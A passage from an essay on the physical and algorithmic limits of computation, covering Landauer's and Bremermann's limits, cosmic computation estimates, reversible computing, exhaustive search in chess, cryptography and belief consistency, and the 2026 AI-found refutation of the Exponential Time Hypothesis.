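| A galaxy as bright as 100 billion Suns | 3.8 × 10^37 | 1.3 × 10^58 |

A colder machine can erase more bits per joule but needs more surface area to radiate its heat. A shell around the Sun that radiated all the Sun's power at 300 K would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At 30 K it could erase ten times as many bits, but it would have to be 100 times wider. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) applies this idea to a galaxy, with about 10^50 tiny computers running at 3 K. Each erases about six billion bits per second, for a total of about 10^60 per second, a hundred times the figure in the table.

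### Waste heat on Earth

On Earth, heat becomes a problem long before the sunlight runs out. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the planet's surface. That is tiny compared with the 2.7 watts per square metre of warming from greenhouse gases, but it grows with energy use even if nobody burns fossil fuels. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming as

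ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1],

where Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the 1,360 watts of sunlight, A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3), and T₀ is its average temperature (288 K). The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Today's waste heat warms the Earth by about 0.01 K.

According to Balbi and Lingam, rapid warming of about 6 K might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42 K could cause the planet to lose its oceans. By their formula, 6 K corresponds to about 20 watts per square metre, or 500 times present energy use. That is 10^16 watts, enough for 3.6 × 10^36 erasures per second. Warming of 42 K corresponds to about 4,300 times present energy use.

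Exponential growth would reach these levels quickly. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, and at that rate it would be 500 times higher in a little over 300 years. If machines wasted a tenth as much heat, the same heat output would come only about 116 years later. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1% annual growth would lead an industrial civilization to make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of starting to grow. Computing alone might reach a limit sooner. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes Laughlin and Adams's estimate, based on Landauer's limit, that if computing keeps growing at its current rate, in about a century it will need more power than the Earth receives.

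Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear or fossil power, because most of the light would have warmed the ground anyway. The additional heat comes from light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected, which is 0.3 watts for each watt collected by perfectly black panels. Covering the whole planet with these panels would collect all the sunlight in the table and warm the Earth by about 27 K. The 3,000-fold increase in energy supply that Forethought assumes on Earth would cause about 10 K of warming with such panels and about 30 K with nuclear power.

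The model probably underestimates warming. It leaves out changes in the atmosphere, and when Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations of industrial regions, it predicted 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations predicted 0.44 to 0.54 K. A civilization erasing many more than 10^36 bits per second would have to do most of its computing in space.

### How much the universe could have computed so far

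Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of a one-kilogram computer, then applied the same method to the observable universe. His *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits since the Big Bang.

He counts one operation each time some part of the universe changes into a state fully distinguishable from its previous one. The spin of an atomic nucleus flipping over is one operation, and so, roughly, is an interaction between two particles. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, the maximum number of such changes depends on the amount of energy and how long it has been there:

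operations ≈ (ρc² × c³t³/ħ) × t = ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

Here ρ is the average density of matter, about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, t is the age of the universe, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The volume c³t³ is roughly the region from which light has had time to reach us. For an age of 13.8 billion years, this region contains about 2 × 10^68 joules, which allows about 2 × 10^102 operations per second. Multiplying by the 4.4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang gives 8 × 10^119 operations. Lloyd ignores factors smaller than about ten, so he rounds this to 10^120.

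To estimate memory, he imagines converting all the matter into radiation, as in his one-kilogram computer. The maximum number of bits is then the number of operations raised to the power 3/4, or 10^90. If gravity can also store information, the Bekenstein bound raises the maximum to about 10^120 bits. Counting gravitational energy only doubles the number of operations. Both gravitational estimates are provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

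This activity consists mostly of particles moving and interacting, and almost none of it is computing in the ordinary sense. Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all human-made computers had performed no more than 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote. He considers it uncontroversial that at most 10^120 operations have been performed so far, and that a quantum computer would need at least that many to simulate the universe's history. Whether the universe is itself a computer is more disputed, and he leaves the question partly open. Like the Margolus-Levitin bound, his ceiling does not strictly limit the number of logical steps.

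### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

Lloyd's estimate covers only the past. In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could go on thinking for ever with a finite store of energy. He assumed that the universe would keep expanding and cooling towards absolute zero, and that minds could move into whatever material was suited to the cold.

Dyson supposed that a creature cooled to a tenth of its temperature would live ten times more slowly but notice no difference. Each thought would need a tenth of the energy, and the creature would have a tenth as many thoughts per year, so its power use would fall to a hundredth. In general, its power use would be proportional to the square of its temperature. If the creature kept cooling, it could have more and more thoughts with the same amount of energy.

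The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. Dyson calculated that the most power a creature can radiate is proportional to T³, while the heat it produces is proportional to T², so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could lose it. His solution was for the creature to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiator keeps working.

Krauss and Starkman (2000) set out the arithmetic in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. If the creature's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^-p, the time it experiences is proportional to the integral of t^(-2p), and the energy it uses to the integral of t^(-3p). When p is 0.4, the integral of t^-0.8 grows without limit and the integral of t^-1.2 approaches a fixed total, so the creature experiences unlimited time using limited energy. The same is true for any p above 1/3 and up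 to 1/2.

In the late 1990s, astronomers found evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. Every observer then has a horizon, a distance beyond which space carries things away faster than light. Quantum theory implies that this horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. Krauss and Starkman point out that this radiation sets a minimum temperature for any creature without a refrigerator, and running a refrigerator would take more energy than it saved. Each thought therefore needs a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite store can support only a finite number of thoughts.

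Krauss and Starkman argue that the hibernation scheme fails even if the universe's expansion does not accelerate, because something has to wake the sleeper, and any alarm clock uses energy and eventually breaks. They also doubt that reversible computing helps, because a mind with finite memory must erase old memories to form new ones. A mind that never erased anything could only rearrange the same data, which they would not call life.

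According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his original scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but later argued that analogue computers could avoid some of the objections. The result also depends on what causes the acceleration. Freese and Kinney found in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that under some alternatives to a cosmological constant, the horizon radiation cools just fast enough for life to continue indefinitely.

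### A limit on all future computation

Given a minimum temperature and a horizon, we can calculate the total computation available. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine a civilization that sends self-replicating machines in every direction at almost the speed of light. The machines turn whatever matter they meet into radiation and beam it home.

Only matter within half the horizon distance is worth collecting, since the expansion would prevent energy sent from farther away from ever arriving. That region is an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, which leaves an average of an eighth of its energy. The civilization therefore receives 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. At the minimum temperature, kT ln 2 is about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so the energy is enough to process

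(3.5 × 10^67) / (2.6 × 10^-53) ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

The machines could instead compute where they are and send back only their answers. This avoids losing energy on the journey, but each machine has limited time before its messages can no longer reach home. Using the Margolus-Levitin bound to count operations, Krauss and Starkman put the total at about a sixth of the first figure.

The future limit is close to Lloyd's total for the past because both formulas combine the same physical constants with the square of a time. Lloyd uses the age of the universe, and Krauss and Starkman use the time scale of its expansion, which is currently about the same. The agreement is therefore not independent evidence for either figure.

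The limit is enormous, but exponential growth would reach it quickly. Krauss and Starkman calculate that Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every 18 months, can't continue for more than 600 years anywhere in the universe.

### Bostrom's estimate

Krauss and Starkman assumed a civilization that wastes almost nothing and computes at almost absolute zero. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more conservative estimate based on designs that engineers have at least outlined. He estimated that if self-replicating probes traveled at 50% to 99% of the speed of light and no aliens stopped them, they could reach about 10^18 to 10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach.

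Around each star, the civilization builds a swarm of solar collectors and uses the energy for ordinary irreversible computing close to Landauer's limit. A star like the Sun supports about 10^47 operations per second, as in the table. Over 10^20 stars, each shining for about 10^18 seconds, the total is

10^47 × 10^20 × 10^18 = 10^85 operations.

Bostrom treats this as a lower bound and converts it into 10^58 simulated human lives, each lasting a century and needing about 10^27 operations. The conversion is less conservative than the rest because it assumes that each operation of the simulated brain erases only one bit. If each operation were an 8-bit multiplication that erased 512 bits, as in the most efficient existing circuits, the number of lives would fall to about 2 × 10^55.

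The efficiency of the computers affects the total more than the number of stars does. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes about 4 × 10^20 reachable stars, slightly more than Bostrom does, but only 10^42 operations per second around each. If the stars shine for as long as in Bostrom's estimate, the total is about 4 × 10^80 operations.

Bostrom noted several ways to get more computation, including reversible computing and waiting for the universe to cool. A civilization could also use the stars' mass instead of just their light. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light during its life. They estimate that stars make up only about 1% of the mass within reach and that most of the rest is dark matter, which may or may not be usable.

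### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization wanting as much computation as possible should collect its resources and then stay mostly inactive until the universe cools. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature. The background radiation is now at about 3 K, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to the minimum set by the cosmological horizon. A joule would then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today, so the mass-energy of the Earth could power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could now. They offer this as a possible reason why we see no aliens, who may be dormant until the universe gets colder.

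They argue that waiting would help even a reversible computer, since it still has to erase some bits. But the full gain of 10^30 is hard to obtain, because computing warms the computer. A civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, using only one watt in total, would stay at 2.8 × 10^-11 K, ten billion billion times the minimum temperature. Because the temperature rises as the fourth root of the power, using the same energy 10,000 times more slowly allows only ten times as many erasures.

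Sandberg and colleagues estimate that, at close to the minimum temperature, the civilization could eventually perform 10^115 erasures, but it would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each one to cool down. They think 10^-8 K is more realistic, since memory made of ordinary matter gains little from being colder. At that temperature, the civilization would run on about 10^10 watts, as much as a large power station, and perform 10^93 erasures over 5.7 × 10^44 years. The same energy used at 3 K would allow about 6 × 10^84. Waiting would therefore realistically multiply the number of erasures by about 300 million, and only if the machinery lasted far longer than protons may.

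Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. Erasing one bit of information uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

Suppose a civilization has two large objects, one hot and one cold. It runs an engine on the heat flowing between them and uses the engine's work to move entropy out of its computer's memory and into the colder object. It can keep erasing bits until the two objects reach the same temperature. If the engine is reversible, the number of bits it can erase is

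(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the objects' total entropy at the start and S_max is their total entropy once their temperatures are equal. The temperature of outer space does not appear in this formula, so the civilization loses nothing by doing the work today. The present universe is full of objects at different temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed that the civilization must dump its entropy into the background radiation.

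Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting could eventually help, but only if the civilization controls all the matter it can reach, so that no entropy leaks irreversibly into space, and has already used up every temperature difference within that matter. Its remaining heat is then useful only because the background is colder. The number of bits it can erase is proportional to the square of the drop in background temperature, so waiting for one large drop allows far more erasures than using each small drop as it happens, which allows almost none. Even then, the civilization could keep erasing bits without waiting if it boxed up some of the background radiation, used it as something colder than its own matter, and repeated this until it controlled all the matter within reach.

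The argument by Bennett and colleagues removes the reason to postpone computing, but a colder universe may still allow additional computation. A civilization could do the first part of its work now and still benefit from the cold later. It would also have a reason to expand quickly, because every star that shines into empty space wastes negentropy. Bennett and colleagues warn that both their model and the one they criticize leave out much of real cosmology, such as how slowly objects exchange heat with very thin radiation.

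### How much depends on reversible computing

All the totals for the future are finite if a cosmological constant drives the expansion, but they range from about 10^80 to 10^120, mostly because they assume different computing temperatures. Krauss and Starkman's 10^120 is 35 orders of magnitude higher than Bostrom's 10^85. Three of those orders of magnitude come from assuming about 1,000 times as much energy, and the other 32 come from computing at 2.7 × 10^-30 K instead of 300 K.

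Both figures are limits on erasure, so a reversible computer could perform many more operations. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 4,000 times the number of bits that the Sun's whole output could erase each second at 300 K. His total for the universe is 10^120 operations, but all the energy he counts could erase only about 10^91 bits at today's background temperature.

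The actual gain depends on the machine's error rate. If one operation in 10^10 goes wrong, error correction takes about one erasure for every 300 million operations, and Bostrom's 10^85 operations become about 3 × 10^93. With one error in 10^20 operations, the total is about 10^103. Running more slowly reduces the energy wasted per step, but Bennett and colleagues point out that if errors occur at a steady rate over time, a slower step is also more likely to go wrong. In that case, there is a most efficient speed, and running below it wastes energy.

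Even these differences matter little for a problem where the number of operations needed grows exponentially with its size. At one operation per case, 10^85 operations would let the café owner check every combination of 282 yes-or-no uncertainties, and 10^120 would let her check every combination of 398. Reversible computing with one error in 10^20 operations would add about 60 uncertainties.

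## What exactly optimal decisions would cost

Lloyd calculated that the universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations in its history. That is enough to check every combination of no more than 398 yes-or-no uncertainties, and many ordinary problems involve more. Exhaustive search could not solve those problems, but it is often not the only way to find the exact optimum.

### Transcomputational problems

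Bremermann drew the line lower. He imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth that had run at his limit for as long as the Earth has existed. With a mass of 6 × 10^24 kilograms, a rate of 2 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, and an age rounded up to ten billion years, it would have processed

(6 × 10^24) × (2 × 10^50) × (3 × 10^17) ≈ 4 × 10^92 bits,

or in round numbers 10^93. He called a problem transcomputational if solving it takes more processing than that.

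Even quite small systems have too many possible states to check one by one. A chip with 309 binary inputs has about 10^93 possible input combinations, so nobody could test it by trying them all. An 18-by-18 grid of black and white squares can show 3 × 10^97 patterns. The retina has roughly a million light-sensitive cells, and even if each could only be on or off, it would have more than 10^300,000 possible states.

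In the 1960s, Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used the limit to argue against trying to understand a complex system by accounting for every interaction among its parts. Even a few hundred parts have too many combinations, so he concluded that the study of such systems would have to become a science of simplification. Bremermann similarly thought that, although faster computers would help, problems with vast numbers of possibilities could be solved only through refinements and tricks.

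The idea makes it easy to confuse the number of possibilities with the amount of work. Suppose 120 people have to work in pairs, some of them refuse to work together, and we want the arrangement with the most willing pairs. There are about 7 × 10^98 ways to pair everyone off, so checking them all would be transcomputational. But in *Galactus the Devourer*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) recounts how Jack Edmonds solved this kind of problem in 1965 with a method whose work grows as n^4, where n is the number of people. For 120 people, that is about 200 million steps. So when we call a problem transcomputational, we can only mean that it is for a particular method, unless someone proves that no better method exists.

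### Checking beliefs for consistency

In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied this sort of arithmetic to rationality. An ideally rational agent has to notice when its beliefs contradict one another. The textbook test is a truth table, which lists every way of making the basic propositions true or false. The beliefs are consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. A table for n independent propositions has 2^n lines.

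Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, which was then an accepted estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for only 138 independent propositions.

The figure is correct. A proton is about 1.7 × 10^-15 metres across, so light crosses it in 5.6 × 10^-24 seconds. At one line per crossing, the computer could check 1.1 × 10^41 lines in 20 billion years (6.3 × 10^17 seconds), about a third of the 3.5 × 10^41 in the table. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, 136 propositions are already too many. Cherniak's machine checks one line at a time, but even Lloyd's much faster one-kilogram computer, checking one line per operation for 13.8 billion years, could complete the table for at most 227 propositions.

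People have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak concluded that no physical agent could meet the ideal standard, and he proposed a "minimal" standard, under which a rational agent makes some, but not all, of the inferences that follow from its beliefs.

Unrelated beliefs can go in separate, smaller tables. If 140 propositions fall into 14 unrelated groups of ten, they need 14 tables of 1,024 lines each, or 14,336 lines in total. The difficulty returns when the groups overlap, because a belief about interest rates may bear on beliefs about the rent, a brother's job and the next election. Ideal rationality also requires correct probabilities, and these are harder to work out than consistency. A single line that makes every belief true proves that the beliefs are consistent, but the probability of a claim depends on all the lines in which it is true.

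### Looking ahead in chess and Go

A chess player has about 35 legal options on a typical turn, and a Go player about 250. Looking d half-moves (turns by one player) ahead in chess therefore means examining about 35^d lines of play. If each line takes one operation, 10^120 operations are enough to look 77 half-moves ahead in chess and 50 in Go. Performing 10^20 times as many operations would add 13 half-moves in chess and 8 in Go.

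A typical chess game between good players lasts about 80 half-moves. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, allowed 1,000 possibilities for each pair of half-moves and estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games of that length. This number equals Lloyd's total for the universe only by coincidence.

Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 positions, far fewer than the number of possible games, because many lines of play lead to the same position. At one operation per position, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could run through all of them in just under a microsecond. To play perfectly, it could start from the checkmates and work backwards, marking each position as a win, a draw or a loss. But storing those marks at 1.6 bits each would take 8 × 10^44 bits, about 40 trillion times what the computer can hold. A machine that stores nothing has to work out a position again every time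 a new line of play reaches it, so its work grows with the number of lines rather than the number of positions.

Storing the whole table at one bit per atomic nucleus would take 8 × 10^19 kilograms of ordinary matter, about a thousandth of the mass of the Moon. Perfect chess by this method is therefore physically possible, although such a table is unlikely to be built. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, too many to examine or store even if the whole universe were used as a computer.

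Some shortcuts give exactly the same answer as a full search. If a player finds one reply that refutes a move, she doesn't need to look at the other replies. Chess programs apply this rule systematically in a method called alpha-beta pruning. If the program happens to try the best replies first, it examines only about the square root of the number of lines, so it can look twice as far ahead with the same work. With the 10^120 operations, it could then search 155 half-moves ahead in chess and 100 in Go.

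### The bounded version of AIXI

Board games have known rules and few options, but an agent that receives one kilobyte of data per turn could receive any of 2^8,192, or about 10^2,466, different observations. It couldn't list the possibilities for even one turn, so it couldn't plan as AIXI does, by averaging over every possible future, even if it already knew the true probabilities.

The computable substitute that Hutter proposed for AIXI, known as AIXI-tl, avoids listing futures. It considers every program of at most *l* bits that could choose its actions, and lets each one run for at most *t* steps per decision. Every program must also put a number on the reward it expects. The agent admits only programs that it can prove never overestimate this number, then follows whichever one promises the most. The number of steps per decision is about

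t × 2^l.

If the agent uses all 10^120 operations on a single decision and gives each program one step, *l* can be at most 398 bits, or 50 bytes, about as many characters as nine English words. A program can do almost nothing in one step, and giving each a billion steps lowers the maximum to 46 bytes. With the same billion steps per program, an agent that used the Sun's whole output at 300 K, erased one bit per step, and made one decision per second could consider programs of up to about 16 bytes. These figures leave out the initial search for proofs, which takes exponentially more time as the proofs get longer.

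A large language model, by comparison, takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The comparison is slightly unfair to AIXI-tl, because a program that learns can be much shorter than the information it eventually stores. But 50 bytes is very little even for a learning program, and learning anything substantial would take far more than a billion steps.

### Guessing a 256-bit key

Designers of a good cipher try to avoid the kind of structure that clever methods can exploit in beliefs and chess positions, so that an attacker who wants the secret key can do no better than try every possibility. A standard 256-bit key has 2^256 ≈ 1.16 × 10^77 possible values. Whether anyone could try them all depends greatly on whether we apply Landauer's limit or Bremermann's.

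Start with Landauer's. If testing a key erases just one bit at 300 K, testing them all takes

(1.16 × 10^77) × (2.87 × 10^-21) = 3.3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun would need about 3 × 10^22 years to supply this energy, two trillion times the age of the universe. A real test would erase thousands of bits per key.

Bremermann's computer with the mass of the Earth would process 8 × 10^74 bits per second, so at one bit per key it would finish in less than two and a half minutes.

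The answers differ because a computer can change state again and again with the same energy, but loses energy as heat whenever it erases a bit. Converting the whole Earth into energy would yield 5.4 × 10^41 joules, enough to erase about 2 × 10^62 bits at 300 K. The Earth-sized computer could therefore finish its search only if it erased no more than one bit for every 600 trillion keys it tested. It would have to be almost perfectly reversible, make almost no errors, and run at a speed it could reach only if all its matter were converted into usable energy.

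The gap of 15 orders of magnitude adds only 49 bits to the key length the attacker can search. With its own mass as fuel, the Earth-sized computer could try every value of a 207-bit key under Landauer's limit, while Bremermann's limit allows a 256-bit key. A 512-bit key would take the same machine 5 × 10^71 years even at Bremermann's rate.

### What quantum search changes

A quantum computer can put all N possible keys into superposition, but a measurement at that point returns one of them at random. The programmer has to make the right key likely to appear before measuring.

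In 1996 Lov Grover showed how a quantum computer can find a right answer in fewer steps than checking possibilities one at a time. A quantum computer assigns each possibility an amplitude, and the probability of finding that possibility is the square of its amplitude. With N equally likely possibilities, each amplitude starts at 1/√N. One step of Grover's algorithm reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude, then reflects every amplitude about the average. At first, each step raises the right answer's amplitude by about 2/√N. After about (π/4)√N steps it is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly find the answer. With a million possibilities, that takes about 785 steps, while checking them one at a time takes an average of half a million.

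For n yes-or-no uncertainties, quantum search takes about √(2^n), or 2^(n/2), steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent, so 10^120 steps cover 797 uncertainties instead of 398. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test possibilities.

The square-root speedup is also hard to exploit in practice. Finding a 256-bit key would take 2.7 × 10^38 consecutive steps, or about 8 × 10^21 years at a billion steps per second. A million quantum computers sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster, because the number of steps each one needs is proportional to the square root of its share of the keys.

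### Exact methods that beat exhaustive search

Simon's travelling salesman had 6 × 10^16 possible round trips through twenty cities. He can find the shortest with far less work because the best way to finish a trip depends on where he is and which cities he has already visited, but not on the order in which he visited them. A program that stores the best partial route for each combination of current city and visited cities takes about n² × 2^n steps, or 400 million for twenty cities. With 10^120 steps, a program could list every route through 81 cities or use this method to solve the problem for 381, though the method would then need far more memory than the universe has.

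Particular cases can be much easier than this. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a chip and proved that no route was shorter. Their program calculated lower limits on the length of a route and used them to rule out almost all the alternatives without checking them one by one. The same method is not guaranteed to work on every map with 85,900 points.

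The best-studied hard problem is 3-SAT. It starts with a list of conditions, each joining three statements or their negations with "or", such as "the rent rises, or the rival opens, or the tram line doesn't". The problem is to decide whether all the conditions can be true together. This is Cherniak's consistency test with beliefs in a standard form. (Putting more complicated beliefs into this form adds extra variables.)

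Each condition excludes one of the eight combinations of its three variables. A program that goes through the variables three at a time and skips the excluded combination needs about 7^(n/3), or 1.91^n, steps instead of 2^n. Better methods skip more combinations, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 whose running time grows as φ^n, where φ is the golden ratio, 1.618. By 2019 the best algorithm took about 1.307^n steps. At that rate Cherniak's 138 propositions would take about 10^16 steps, which is well within reach of present-day computers.

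| Growth in the number of steps | Largest n with 10^120 steps | Largest n with 10^140 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n (exhaustive search) | 398 | 465 |
| 1.618^n (1985 algorithm) | 574 | 669 |
| 2^(n/2) (quantum search) | 797 | 930 |
| 1.307^n (2019 algorithm) | about 1,030 | about 1,200 |
| 2^√n (hypothetical) | about 159,000 | about 216,000 |
| n^3 (hypothetical) | 10^40 | 5 × 10^46 |

The table ignores smaller factors, which can be large in practice. Switching from exhaustive search to the 2019 algorithm gains far more than multiplying the hardware by 10^20. But as long as the running time is a fixed number raised to the power n, the limit on n stays in the hundreds or low thousands. An algorithm whose running time did not have this form could have a very different limit.

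### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If ETH is true, researchers might keep lowering the base of the exponential running time, from 1.618 to 1.307 and further, but they could never bring it arbitrarily close to 1. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assume ETH.

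AI models proved it false in October 2026. OpenAI announced its model's proof on 26 October, and Anthropic published an independent one within about a day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output (tokens are short pieces of text, typically words or parts of words). Both companies also produced versions of their proofs that the proof checker Lean has verified.

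The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a formula with n variables and m conditions as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Each O stands for an unspecified constant. The algorithm also handles conditions that join more than three statements, as long as the length of the conditions is fixed. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

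Both algorithms count all the solutions instead of looking for one, which makes them more relevant to ideal choice than a consistency test. If the café owner's cases are all equally likely, the probability that the new branch makes a profit is the number of profitable cases divided by the total. An agent that could count the profitable cases quickly could calculate exact probabilities without checking each case.

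Other researchers soon simplified the argument. Shiva Kintali's version, posted the same week, shows that for any ε greater than zero there is an algorithm whose exponential part is only 2^(εn), though two other constants also depend on ε. In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that they developed it with extensive help from ChatGPT.

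### When the new algorithms start to help

The expression log log n / √log n does shrink towards zero, but incredibly slowly. Suppose, generously, that the constant in the exponent is 1 and logarithms are to base 2. The exponent is then this fraction of what exhaustive search needs:

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 100% |
| 2^64 ≈ 2 × 10^19 | 75% |
| 2^256 ≈ 10^77 | 50% |
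| 2^1,024 ≈ 10^308 | 31% |
| 2^65,536 ≈ 10^19,728 | 6% |

The 2019 algorithm has an exponent of 0.39n at every size. Even on this generous assumption, the new algorithm would overtake it only at about 10^168 variables.

The real algorithms need still larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size at which the algorithm first does anything except exhaustive search. The version in the main text does only exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix, which achieves the running time above, does the same on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 (about 10^39,456) variables and conditions.

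Other figures for OpenAI's algorithm are less reliable. Recht got a threshold of 10^(10^25) by asking ChatGPT, whereas Szeider published a program that reproduces the calculation in exact arithmetic. The news article *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) gives about 10^2,389 variables as the point where the computer-checked bound becomes the better one, but attributes this only to "outside estimates".

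*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines how low the threshold for Anthropic's algorithm could go with the best possible tuning. The algorithm works in levels, and each additional level squares the number of nodes in the network it has to process but reduces the exponent only by a constant factor. Starting from ten nodes, adding five levels raises the number to 10^32, and adding ten raises it to 10^1,024. Using a simplified model of the running time, the paper concludes that no algorithm of this design can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, or 10^1,806.

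All of these inputs are too large to exist. Lloyd's highest estimate of the universe's memory is about 10^120 bits, too few to store a formula with 10^168 variables, let alone 10^1,806. Computer scientists call algorithms that are faster only on such large inputs galactic algorithms. For any decision an agent in this universe could face, the 2026 algorithms are no faster than earlier ones.

The refutation is still important here. Before October 2026, someone who argued that exact planning must always be exponentially hard could cite a hypothesis that most experts believed, but that hypothesis has now been refuted. The lower limit of 2^6,000 variables applies to one design, and a different one might do better at sizes that matter.

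### Problems the new algorithms do not reach

A faster method for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if that problem translates into 3-SAT without growing too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several such problems. One is Vertex Cover, an example of which is posting guards at as few street corners as possible so that every street has a guard on at least one end.

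The same paper finds no such translation if the guards' posts must also form a connected network. The natural way to express this condition uses about n log n variables for n corners, so 1,000 corners need around 10,000 variables. That extra factor of log n is larger than everything the new algorithms save. Fortnow notes that the new algorithms also don't improve on the best general method for the travelling salesman problem, which still takes about 2^n steps.

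Some older conclusions have lost their support, though no one has disproved them. For example, picking a team of ten people who all get along from 1,000 candidates means choosing among 2.6 × 10^23 possible teams. If ETH were true, the exponent in the running time would have to grow in proportion to team size. It may still have to, but ETH is no longer a reason to think so.

A weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, survives. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed it in 1990, before ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. It therefore rules out 2^√n and even 2^(n^0.99) steps. The new algorithms save much less than that, since √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The paper also shows that many of the old hardness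 results hold in a weaker form under this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a guarantee of solving every formula with the 159,000 variables in the table above is out of reach, though it doesn't apply to any particular formula.

### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P and NP are equal, but most computer scientists think they are different.

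Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in late November 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his confidence that they differ fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then rose to 96% on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture. They proved that calculating a quantity called the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Theorists had long seen this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson thinks a proof that P and NP differ could come at any time.

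Knowing whether P equals NP would not settle what a real agent can compute. If they are equal, the polynomial-time algorithm might still be too slow to use. Recht points out that n^1000 is polynomial. With 10^120 steps, an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps could not handle even two variables. If P and NP differ, that rules out polynomial-time algorithms but not ones that take 2^√n or n^(log n) steps. With 10^120 steps, an n^(log n) algorithm could handle about 10^6 variables.

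Perfect play in games can be harder than anything in NP. To show that a move wins, a player must have an answer to every possible reply at every later turn, so a winning strategy may be far too long for anyone to check. In the 1980s mathematicians proved that perfect play on an n-by-n board takes exponential time in Go under Japanese rules, and in chess without the rule that ends a game after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move. These proofs don't depend on ETH or on P versus NP, so no future algorithm can remove the exponential growth from every problem of choosing the best action. They show only how the time grows as n increases, so how much work perfect play takes on the ordinary 8-by-8 chessboard remains open.

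## What additional computation buys an agent that approximates

An agent that lacks the computation to find the best option may still find one that is almost as good. The travelling salesman problem shows how close it can get.

### A route through 1.9 million cities

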